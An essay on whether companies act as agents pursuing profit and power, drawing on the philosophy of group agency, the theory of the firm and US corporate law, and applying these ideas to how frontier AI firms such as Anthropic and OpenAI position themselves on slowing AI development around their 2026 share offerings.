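# Corporate agency and AI: whether firms pursue profit and power as agents, and how this shapes their stance on slowing AI development

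## What it means to say that a company wants something

The question of corporate agency is whether an organised group of people, such as a firm, can have goals and beliefs of its own, or whether only its members can. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued over it, because courts punish companies, economists predict their behaviour and the public blames them, all of which treat a company as something that makes decisions. The question matters for artificial intelligence because a few firms, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general models. When one of them calls for slower development, or resists it, people often explain its position by saying that it wants profit or power.

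Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a hard case for that explanation. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of serious failure (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). In October the company told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" (quoted in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a sceptical Los Angeles Times column on the share offering). It went ahead with the $81.3 billion offering on 19 November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, had acted similarly earlier in the year. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both companies published warnings about the pace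 of AI, released new flagship models and filed confidentially for a listing within one fortnight in June.

Critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings about AI help sell its product, since they cast the company as the safe supplier of a dangerous technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Amodei calls the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". Both accounts assume that the company has purposes and can be sincere or insincere about them.

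### Three claims in one sentence

Anyone who says that a company wants profit and power makes three claims at once:

a. The firm is an agent, that is, something that has goals and acts on its beliefs in order to reach them.

b. Its goals are profit and power, rather than a stated mission, say, or the mere survival of the organisation.

c. Those goals explain the position it takes on AI.

A firm could be an agent and have goals other than profit and power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a public share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A stated purpose is weak evidence of a company's actual goals. The Los Angeles Times columnist recalls "Don't be evil", the motto linked with Google's founders when the company listed its shares, and the privacy charges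 that the US Federal Trade Commission brought against Google seven years later. Google's history does not show how Anthropic will behave, but it is a reason to look at a company's conduct before its mission statement.

Even if a firm seeks profit, that motive may not explain what it says about AI. An observer can say that a company calling for a slowdown hopes to burden its competitors or reassure its customers, and that a company opposing one wants to keep selling. If profit fits both positions equally well, it doesn't explain why a company took one rather than the other. The explanation is informative only if it rules out some behavior in advance, such as a profit-seeking firm accepting a large cost that its rivals escape. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that would be too expensive for someone insincere.

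In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. This position is equally consistent with a company protecting its income and with one that fears the technology but expects that pausing alone would give the lead to someone less careful.

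### What a corporation is

The law treats a corporation as a person in its own right. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and it continues to exist when the people in it leave. Shareholders put in money in exchange for shares, each of which carries a claim on part of the company's value and usually a vote. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and the other managers who run the business from day to day.

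A company's board can remove the people who run it. In June 2018, Intel's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, after the company learned of a past consensual relationship with an employee that violated its non-fraternization policy. The board named the finance chief, Bob Swan, interim chief executive.

Limited liability means that shareholders can generally lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought Anthropic stock at the offer price of $83 can lose $83 a share, even if the company collapses with debts far larger than its assets, or one of its models does more damage than the company could ever pay for. Suppliers and injured people can claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' personal property. This rule lets strangers fund risky ventures. It also means that shareholders get all of the gain while other people bear part of the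 worst losses, which matters a good deal when a product's makers themselves speak of catastrophe.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Voting power also doesn't always match ownership. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, while a separate trust elects most of the board. A firm's controllers are the people who can actually decide what it does, whether founders, directors, large shareholders or trustees.

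### Group agent, as-if model, instrument

There are three rival ways to understand the statement that a company wants something.

The most literal meaning is that the company is a group agent: an organised group that forms goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them fairly consistently. Its goals would be found in its charter, budgets, hiring and contracts, and no single member would need to share them. Members' goals can differ from the company's. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, could leave or lose morale if they come to feel that it is not living up to those values (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Contracts can also hold a firm to a course after the people who signed them have changed their minds. Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion for computing capacity (Anews, *Anthropic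 shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). That total overstates how tightly it is bound, because it can leave its agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 (Business Today, *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, 2026).

Economists who use the more modest as-if model treat a firm as if it pursued a goal, usually profit, because this assumption predicts the firm's conduct. They don't claim that the firm has a mind. An investor can forecast that Google will build data centres where demand is growing without any view on whether Google has desires. The model predicts less over longer time horizons, because more kinds of conduct become consistent with seeking profit. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, and Google's parent and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in, yet all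 three may be pursuing profit ten years out.

"The company" may also be only a short name for the people who control it and use it as a tool. On this view, Anthropic wants whatever Amodei and his six co-founders all want. Explaining both the warnings and the share sale then means explaining the motives of these seven people, including what they believe about the danger and what they stand to gain.

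A change of leadership is the most useful test of these accounts. If a firm is an instrument, its new controllers should be able to change its goals, whereas a group agent's goals should largely stay the same. Continuity would not distinguish a group agent from a firm that only behaves as if it sought profit, because the new managers face the same market pressures as the old ones. Five days after Huang left Nvidia, its interim chief executive said the company's product plans were on track, but that is far too soon to be strong evidence. Different accounts may also fit different companies. A firm with a single dominant founder is more likely to be an instrument than one with scattered shareholders.

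### How the companies earn money from AI

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which rise with the amount of work the models do, and the rest comes from subscriptions. Nearly half of its revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting effect. It had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and the notes became a larger liability on paper as its valuation rose. Its operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, compared with a reported $10.9 billion at OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers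 and began selling advertising this year.

Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, fund AI largely from advertising. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet earned $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter, though its cloud business, which rents out computing power and sells Google-designed chips, doubled in a year. Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion in revenue for the same quarter. All but $1.5 billion of that came from advertising, according to *Meta-Aktie* (2026), a German investors' analysis. Meta's finance chief credits AI recommendations with improving advertising income.

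Other companies sell the chips and computing power that AI depends on. Nvidia supplies the chips, and its sales to the largest cloud companies reached $60.1 billion in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Microsoft rents out computing power and offers other companies' models to its cloud customers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI developer xAI in February 2026. It now earns money from the Grok models, the coding tool Cursor and leasing data centres to competitors, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the AI unit's results. Venture investors such as Altimeter Capital, an early backer of Anthropic, buy shares in young companies and profit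 if they can later sell them for more. Altimeter's chief executive recommended Anthropic's public offering to a conference audience in the week of the listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Some of these companies' financial figures have been checked more thoroughly than others. US rules require an outside auditor to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's 2025 revenue, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Companies report their own quarterly results without a full audit. OpenAI is private, and its figures reach the public through unnamed sources, as in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

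| Company | Income from AI | Latest revenue | Capital spending or commitments | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees, subscriptions | About $17bn (July–September 2026); $4.59bn (2025) | $895.4bn in computing commitments, about $70bn due within a year | 2025: audited (Financial Express). Others: company-stated (Anews) |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, usage fees, advertising | About $10bn (July–September) | Not published | Press-reported (The Straits Times) |
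| Alphabet (Google) | Cloud, chips, advertising | $127.6bn, of which cloud $30.7bn (July–September) | $51.4bn in the quarter; $195–205bn planned for 2026 | Company-stated (IBTimes UK) |
| Meta | Better-targeted advertising | $64.6bn (July–September) | $34.9bn in the quarter; $135–145bn planned for 2026 | Company-stated (Meta; *Meta-Aktie*) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Computing leases, Grok, Cursor | $7.56bn, AI unit only (July–September) | $16.44bn, AI unit only | Company-stated (EconoTimes) |
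| Microsoft | Computing leases, resale of models | $44.9bn due from Anthropic over several years | – | Stated by Anthropic (Los Angeles Times) |
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8bn, of which data centres $107.6bn (quarter to 25 October) | $390bn in supply commitments | Company-stated (Tom's Hardware) |
| Venture investors | Resale of early shares | – | – | – |

Statements about future income deserve even more caution. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue (its latest rate of sales projected over twelve months) would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

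If these firms do seek profit, a slowdown would cost some more than others. Delaying a model would hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's main business, whereas Meta would still sell advertisements. Nvidia would lose little if one customer paused and others bought the chips it would have taken, but a lot if they all paused. Some firms also depend on competitors as customers. A single buyer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so SpaceX could also be hurt if Anthropic decided to train less.

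### What "slowing" can mean

A slowdown is any deliberate delay in the training, internal use or release of more capable models. A pause is a complete but temporary stop. In public debate, people use these words for at least four different acts.

- Delaying a release. The company has built the model but keeps it from customers, or gives it to only a few. Alphabet did the latter in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it offered at first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The company forgoes sales, but the model exists and its own staff can use it.

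- Delaying a training run. Training is the long computation, on very large numbers of chips, that produces a model. Putting it off holds back the capability itself. The bills for reserved computing power still arrive, though the company can use the idle chips to serve customers with older models.

- Limiting internal use. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, and Amodei attributes much of the recent acceleration to this. Outsiders can hardly observe it. A company could hold back every release for a year and still advance at full speed behind closed doors.

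- A coordinated pause. Several companies, or several countries, stop together under an agreement or a law. Nobody who takes part falls behind the others, but each needs some way to check that the rest have stopped, and the agreement does not bind those who stay out.

Even "slower" needs a point of comparison. Amodei told the broadcaster CNBC on the day of the listing that AI assistance had taken the industry from 60 miles an hour to a point where it could go 200, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. At that speed, the company would be going slower than it could but 50% faster than before. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is consistent with Amodei's claim to be pacing the work, because he was comparing the company's speed with how fast it could go,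 not with its past speed. He also pledged that day to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, but gave no date or speed by which an outsider could tell whether the company had kept the pledge.

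## How a group can have goals of its own

When Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment, he spoke for the whole company. Most of its employees had no part in the pledge, and he may leave while the company carries on. If the pledge expressed Anthropic's intention and not only Amodei's, that intention must arise from what many people decide and do. Philosophers have offered two main accounts of how this could happen, one based on a company's internal rules and the other on what any agent must be able to do.

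### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. An organisation chart shows who holds which post and who answers to whom. A set of recognition rules, most of them contained in company policy, determines which decisions count as the company's own. A rule might require a board vote for any contract above a certain value. French held that when a decision passes through the right posts and fits established policy, the company has acted intentionally and for its own reasons.

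He illustrated this with three executives who must decide whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. With staff reports in front of them, they vote to join. Even if one hopes for a promotion and another has taken a bribe, Gulf Oil's reason for joining is the one its policy supplies, that membership would be profitable, and not either of those personal motives.

French's account explains how a company's reasons can differ from its employees' private motives. Critics replied that real companies often make decisions informally, and that the official structure explains little when they do. French also left a larger objection unanswered, which is that people write company policy, so the company's reasons are simply the recorded reasons of whoever wrote it. Answering this objection would require showing that a company can reach a judgment that most of the people in charge of it do not share.

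### The robot and the bottles

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is the best-known defence of the idea, began with a simpler question: what does anything need in order to be an agent? Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, answers with an imaginary robot. It stands six inches high on wheels, with eyes on stalks and two small arms, on a table with half a dozen bottles. Whenever a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls over to it and sets it upright. It does nothing when all the bottles are standing. People would naturally call this robot an agent, he argues, because it has three things:

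a. Representations of its surroundings. It reacts differently to fallen bottles and standing ones.

b. A purpose, which is to have the bottles upright.

c. The capacity to act on that purpose in line with its representations.

The robot can't work in the dark, a photograph of a fallen bottle will fool it, and it may knock a bottle off the edge of the table. It still counts as an agent, because an agent only has to be reliable in normal conditions.

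This definition is functional because it depends on what a thing does, not what it is made of. Birds, cats and dogs all meet it. A sunflower that turns with the sun does not, because an agent must adapt its behaviour to more varied circumstances than a change in the sun's angle (Pettit, 2023, *Five elements of group agency*). Pettit makes a similar distinction between groups. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but the way they are organised does not determine what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has standing procedures for making new plans in new situations, and these procedures keep operating when its personnel change.

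Most companies would pass this test, and Pettit calls this sense of agency generous. But a thousand employees carrying out one owner's orders would pass it too, and the goals they pursued would be the owner's. For a company to have goals of its own, its procedures must do more than relay what somebody already thinks.

### Three directors and a dangerous model

List and Pettit base their argument for that independence on a problem with voting. Suppose a board of three directors must decide whether to delay releasing a new AI model. They have agreed to delay if the model is dangerous and a delay would help, and to release it otherwise. Director A believes both things and votes to delay. Director B thinks the model is dangerous but a delay would not help. Director C thinks a delay would help if the model were dangerous, but believes it is safe.

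| | Is the model dangerous? | Would delay help? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority opinions are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. By two votes to one on each question, the board holds that the model is dangerous, that a delay would help, and that there should be no delay. This pattern first attracted attention in law, where a panel of judges can find, by separate majorities, that a contract existed, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant owes nothing. Pettit calls the general pattern the discursive dilemma.

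The board can't act on all three majority views. If it votes only on the two premises and accepts what follows from them, it delays the release even though two of the three directors oppose this. If it votes only on the conclusion, it releases the model. It would then have to give up one of the premises or have no coherent explanation for a regulator who asked why it released a model it considered dangerous when a delay would have helped.

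Pettit describes a procedure that avoids the contradiction. After each vote, the members check whether the result fits what they have already accepted. If it doesn't, they identify the votes that clash and agree to reject at least one. They choose which to reject, so the same three opinions can produce different company positions.

The result depends on the order of the votes if the board lets earlier votes stand. If the directors vote on the premises first, they commit to a delay. If they first vote against a delay and then agree that the model is dangerous, they must, to stay consistent, record that a delay would not help, which only B believes. If, after rejecting a delay, they instead agree that a delay would help, they must record that the model is safe, which only C believes. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide whether the company's official view is that its model is dangerous,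 without changing any director's mind.

### What the impossibility result shows

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a large class of other voting rules would not solve the problem either. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge a set of connected propositions that includes at least two independent claims, their conjunction, and the negations of all three. It places four conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's.

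a. Universal domain. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.

b. Anonymity. All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap opinions.

c. Systematicity. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

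d. Collective rationality. The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.

No rule can meet all four demands, and the three directors show why for a board of their size. Let *p* stand for "the model is dangerous" and *q* for "a delay would help". A and B accept *p*, A and C accept *q*, and B and C accept "not both *p* and *q*". Each proposition has two supporters. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which two they are, and under systematicity, the rule must treat the three propositions alike. The board must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting them all is also a contradiction, because the board must then accept the opposite of each, so it holds "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both *p* and *q*". Under universal domain, the rule cannot set this case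 aside.

The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so raising the voting threshold doesn't help. If the board required unanimity, for example, it would have no view on any of the three questions, which violates collective rationality.

A working board has to relax one of the demands. It can give up anonymity by letting one person decide everything. It can appoint only directors who think alike, which makes troublesome combinations of opinion unlikely but leaves fewer people likely to notice a shared mistake. It can leave a question open, but if it has a finished model, it delays the release for as long as it fails to decide. Or it can give up systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others, as a board does when it votes on premises and derives the conclusion.

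The majority's judgments contradict each other, so any complete and consistent set the three directors adopt, by whatever procedure, must include at least one judgment that two of them reject. French's account lacked a judgment like this, which belongs to the company but not to most of the people in charge of it.

Despite this result, someone who knew every director's opinion and the board's exact procedure could work out the company's position, though not by taking each question separately and asking what most directors think. The theorem also doesn't show how often real boards split in this way, and a board whose members agree on everything never will.

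### Does the dilemma need an agent to start with?

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, questions whether the majority's contradiction is a problem for anybody. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Most want the diving, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. The station may have a scheduling problem, but no viewer holds contradictory views, because a different pair makes up the majority on each question. A contradiction is irrational only within a single point of view, so the directors' votes seem irrational only if the board is already an agent. In that case, the dilemma can't explain how a group becomes one.

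Townsend goes on to show that Pettit's theory does have a reply. Unlike the viewers, judges on a panel share a purpose. Each judge intends that they achieve it together, intends to do part of the work, and believes that the others intend the same, and all are aware of this. These intentions belong to individuals and don't require a group mind. They give each judge a reason to remove contradictions that would get in the way of the purpose.

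Townsend accepts that this can explain why members feel pressure to be consistent, but he doubts that it explains how they respond. Adopting a new procedure looks like something the group itself would have to do, which makes the account circular again. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as an agent depends partly on recognition by other people. This suggestion works well for companies. Founders and legislators set up a board's powers before its first vote, so a new company doesn't have to create itself, and courts, lenders and customers hold the company to what it decides. But the suggestion also makes corporate agency depend more on outsiders than List and Pettit's robot example suggests, since the robot would go on righting bottles if nobody were watching.

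### The case against group agents

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three kinds of doubt about group agency. Some people take it as a metaphor, some think the agency really belongs to particular individuals, and some think social theory can do without it.

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that a group can act as one body when its members authorise a person, or an assembly that decides by majority, to speak for them. Either way the group has no mind of its own, because it relies on that person's judgement or the assembly's vote. On this view, Anthropic's pledge to take its time means whatever its authorised representatives meant by it.

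Pettit concedes that a group with a single ruler might be better described as one powerful individual with many helpers. For assemblies, he answers Hobbes with the discursive dilemma, in which a majority can produce a set of views that no agent could act on. The members then have to construct a position instead of adopting the majority's. Hobbes may therefore be right about companies with one dominant founder and wrong about others. A spokesman's authority also lasts only while members accept it, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave over the dismissal of the chief executive.

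Economists have tended to raise a different objection. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction through which managers, workers, investors, suppliers and customers contract with one another. Each of these people has aims, and the firm's behaviour results from their bargains, much as the price of wheat results from many sales. On their view, asking what a company wants is as mistaken as asking what the wheat market wants.

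Pettit objects that the comparison between companies and markets rests on a bad inference. Trees are made of cells and are not agents, but it doesn't follow that animals, which are also made of cells, are not agents. Similarly, companies and markets may both consist of contracts while only companies have a structure for making decisions. The web-of-contracts view therefore does not rule out corporate agency, though Pettit's argument gives no reason to believe in it.

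A stronger reason is that contracts leave some decisions to the firm. Anthropic has the right to leave its computing agreements with SpaceX early, for example, but that doesn't settle whether it should. Somebody has to weigh the company's needs, its money and its other suppliers, and then decide in the company's name. Nobody in a market has the job of deciding for the whole market. The contract view still helps predict how individuals will respond when their pay or risks change, and it corrects the idea that everyone in a firm has the same goals. It is less useful for explaining the decisions that contracts leave to the firm.

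Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher, accepts that companies have decision structures but denies that this makes them agents. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he gives what he calls a deflationary account, based on status roles. These are positions that exist because people collectively accept them, and that their holders fill partly by using their own judgment. When a finance chief signs a loan agreement, for example, everyone treats her signature as the company's borrowing, but only she has signed anything. The company outlasts its staff because new people take over the same roles.

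Ludwig's account explains the case of the three directors rather well. Suppose they vote on the premises and so delay the release. Three people accepted a procedure, followed it, and carried out the result, two of them against their own opinion because their roles required it. That description is complete without mentioning a group mind. The discursive dilemma shows that a company's position can differ from the majority's opinion, but individuals still caused the difference.

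A defender of group agency can reply that outsiders almost never have such a description. Many different combinations of votes and motives could have led to the same delay, and a supplier or regulator who knows the company's established aims can often predict its next step without knowing how individuals voted or why. If so, it is useful to describe the company as having goals, even though individuals carry out every action. The strength of this reply depends largely on how accurate such predictions are.

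In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, challenges List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real. In another paper, he argues that they overlook how members act strategically toward one another. Suppose again that the three directors vote on premises, and that B thinks the model is dangerous but expects an honest vote to lead to a delay he considers pointless. He can vote that the model is safe. The board then finds, by two votes to one, that there is no danger, and it releases the model. An outsider who relied on the minutes would conclude that the company believes its model is safe and would expect it to spend little on safeguards. Yet two of the three directors think the model is dangerous and might well approve the spending.

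The problem is worst in small groups whose members know each other's opinions and care a lot about the outcome, as in most boardrooms. It is less serious for routine decisions that pass through hundreds of people, few of whom can foresee how their own contribution will affect the result. The agent model is therefore likely to predict how a company handles its ordinary business better than how its board will vote on a single major question, such as whether to pause AI development.

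### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March raised a more practical difficulty in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that groups of people, unlike individuals, do not have goals. A firm is a coalition of managers, employees, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things, and its official goals are the terms of a bargain between them. Members persuade one another to stay in the coalition by offering money or promises about policy. For example, the sales staff might accept a safety review in return for a fixed launch date.

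Such bargains rarely settle the underlying conflict. Cyert and March described how firms live with it:

- Each department pursues its own target, whether for sales, costs or production, and the firm doesn't combine these into one overall aim.

- Managers look for results that are good enough on each target, which leaves room for conflicting demands that a search for the best result would not.

- The firm attends to its goals one after another. It may concentrate on safety after an accident and on sales after a bad quarter, and so it never has to rank them.

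This is a more serious challenge than Ludwig's, because it questions whether groups have the consistency that List and Pettit require of an agent. If an AI company's researchers want more time for testing, its sales staff want an early release, and its leaders give way to each in turn, there may be no fact about which the company wants. Its public warnings and its rapid releases could then both be sincere, because they come from different parts of the coalition. Someone who accused the company of hypocrisy would be wrongly treating it as unified.

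The coalition view has limits too. A company can't use the same chips for safety testing and training at the same time, so whoever sets the budget has to weigh one against the other, even if people avoid doing so in conversation. If the share that goes to each stays much the same for years, through good quarters and bad, the bargain has become something like a settled goal. A company may also be united on some matters and divided on others. Almost every firm pays its debts whatever its departments think of one another, but a firm might have no stable view about how fast AI should advance.

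### Agency, responsibility and consciousness

Something can be an agent without being morally responsible for what it does, as the bottle robot shows. For Pettit, a responsible agent must also face a choice that matters, be in a position to judge the options by common standards, and be able to act on that judgment.

Pettit thinks companies meet these conditions because they can speak for themselves and commit themselves. Someone who merely reports an intention, as one might report a stranger's, can later say the report was mistaken. A company can't use that excuse when its authorised officers have signed a loan, because their signature created the intention to repay. Pettit also argues that a company claiming it can't tell right from wrong would refute itself, because it would need to understand those words to make the claim. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a lawyer could write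 the statement using her own understanding of right and wrong, which wouldn't settle whether the company has one too.

*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues the opposite. It holds that regarding companies as moral agents is a mistake, and that efforts to make them responsible have achieved little as a direct result. It proposes pursuing social responsibility as a political goal instead. Whether groups can be held responsible is partly independent of whether group agency helps predict behaviour. Moen denies that it helps, but accepts that it may be right to hold some groups responsible, in addition to their members or in their place.

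List and Pettit's definition does not require an agent to feel anything. Medieval lawyers had already separated agency from consciousness. Pope Innocent IV held in 1246 that a body such as the University of Paris could not be excommunicated because it had no soul to send to hell, while lawyers argued that it could still answer for its actions in court. Calling an AI company an agent therefore does not suggest that it is greedy or afraid in the way a person can be.

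### Marks of agency that an outsider can observe

Outsiders can't attend board meetings, but they can look for three signs that a company has goals of its own.

A group with goals of its own keeps them when its people change. Market pressure alone can keep a company seeking profit under new managers, so it is much stronger evidence of such goals when successors keep up something the market does not reward, such as a costly safety commitment. Even then, the old leaders may have chosen successors who agree with them, so the best evidence is a commitment kept by a leader whom someone else appointed.

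One sign that a company is a group agent is that it corrects its inconsistencies. Suppose a company tells legislators that its next model is too dangerous to rush, while promising investors an early launch. When a journalist or regulator points this out, a group agent should change one position or the other, and its budgets and schedules should change to match. A coalition of the kind Cyert and March described would more likely keep both statements and respond to whichever audience was complaining at the time. A new press release is poor evidence of correction, because it is easy to issue and may change nothing else.

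An agent with a goal finds another way to reach it when the first is blocked. The robot steers toward a bottle from wherever it is, and a company with a real aim should be similarly flexible. If a company wants the industry to slow down and its competitors refuse to sign an agreement, it can support a law, pay for better ways to check what other developers are doing, or delay its own training. It might reasonably decline to delay alone if it believes that only a joint slowdown would reduce the danger, but that belief gives it no reason to neglect the other two options. But an observer has to name the aim before the obstacle appears, because almost anything the company does afterwards can look like a new route to some goal.

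## What pushes firms toward profit, and how far it succeeds

Profit is the aim that people most often attribute to a company, and it has a more precise definition than most stated missions. A firm's profit in any year is its revenue minus its costs. Economists say that a firm maximises profit if, out of all the actions open to it, it takes the one with the highest expected value of

V = π₀ + π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + …

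Here π₀ is this year's profit, π₁ is next year's, and so on. The rate *r* is the yearly return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk, and dividing by 1 + *r* adjusts for later money being worth less.

People who say that a firm seeks profit may mean V (the present value of its future profits), this quarter's profit, or the share price. The share price is roughly investors' current estimate of V, minus the firm's debts, divided by the number of shares. Suppose an AI company can release a model now and earn $2 billion at once, or test it for another year and then earn $2.6 billion because fewer customers will leave after a failure. If the discount rate *r* is 10%, the later sum is worth about $2.36 billion today. Waiting therefore gives the higher V, although it lowers this quarter's profit by $2 billion. The share price could rise or fall, depending on whether investors believe the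 company's reason for waiting.

In a survey of 401 financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to report smoother earnings.

### What the law requires of directors

Directors of an American company have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally on behalf of others. Under the doctrine of shareholder primacy, they should run the company for its shareholders' financial benefit.

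The case lawyers most often cite for this doctrine is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, which had just earned $60 million in a year. He stopped its special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned to double the size of the factory. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court calculated that the price cut gave up at least $48 million a year. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. They held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", so its directors may choose how to pursue profit but may not give it up to benefit other people.

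The court upheld an order for a special dividend of about $19 million but refused to stop the expansion, because Ford could raise prices again later and judges "are not business experts". Rhee (2023), a legal scholar, regards the famous remark about profit as unnecessary. The opinion supports this reading, since a settled rule already let the court order a dividend when directors withheld one without good reason.

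A Delaware court took a similar line in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and eBay owned 28.4% of it. When eBay began to compete with the site, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a poison pill, a device that makes it very costly for an outsider to acquire a large block of shares. They said it would protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge cancelled the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit company can't use one to defend a strategy that openly rejects making shareholders richer. But he added that courts will not question directors' rational judgment that higher wages or a gift to charity will eventually benefit shareholders. His ruling did not require craigslist to charge for its free advertisements.

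Ford and the craigslist directors got into legal trouble largely because they admitted that they did not want more profit. The business judgment rule makes directors much safer if they give a business reason for the same conduct. Courts presume that directors with no personal stake in a decision made it carefully and in good faith, and do not reconsider its merits. Texas wrote the rule into statute in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Summary of Recent Changes to Delaware, Nevada, and Texas Corporate Law* (2025). A Delaware court applied it in April 2026 to the supermarket chain Market Basket, whose board had dismissed a very successful chief executive. The court held that directors may weigh more than financial results, according to Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal*.

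Directors' discretion also covers carelessness about safety, up to a point. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after a door plug blew off one of its planes in 2024. In August 2026 a Delaware judge sided with the board, which had set up a safety committee and received regular reports. Shareholders must show that directors consciously neglected their duty, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*. No Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

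Delaware has little power to demand more, because companies can register elsewhere. Mondaq's *2025 Delaware Year In Review* reports that Tesla and several others left after a court cancelled Elon Musk's 2018 pay award, and that the legislature responded with a law that makes it harder to sue over deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. The state's Supreme Court has since upheld that law, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Statutory Safe Harbors for Conflict‑of‑Interest and Controller Transactions*.

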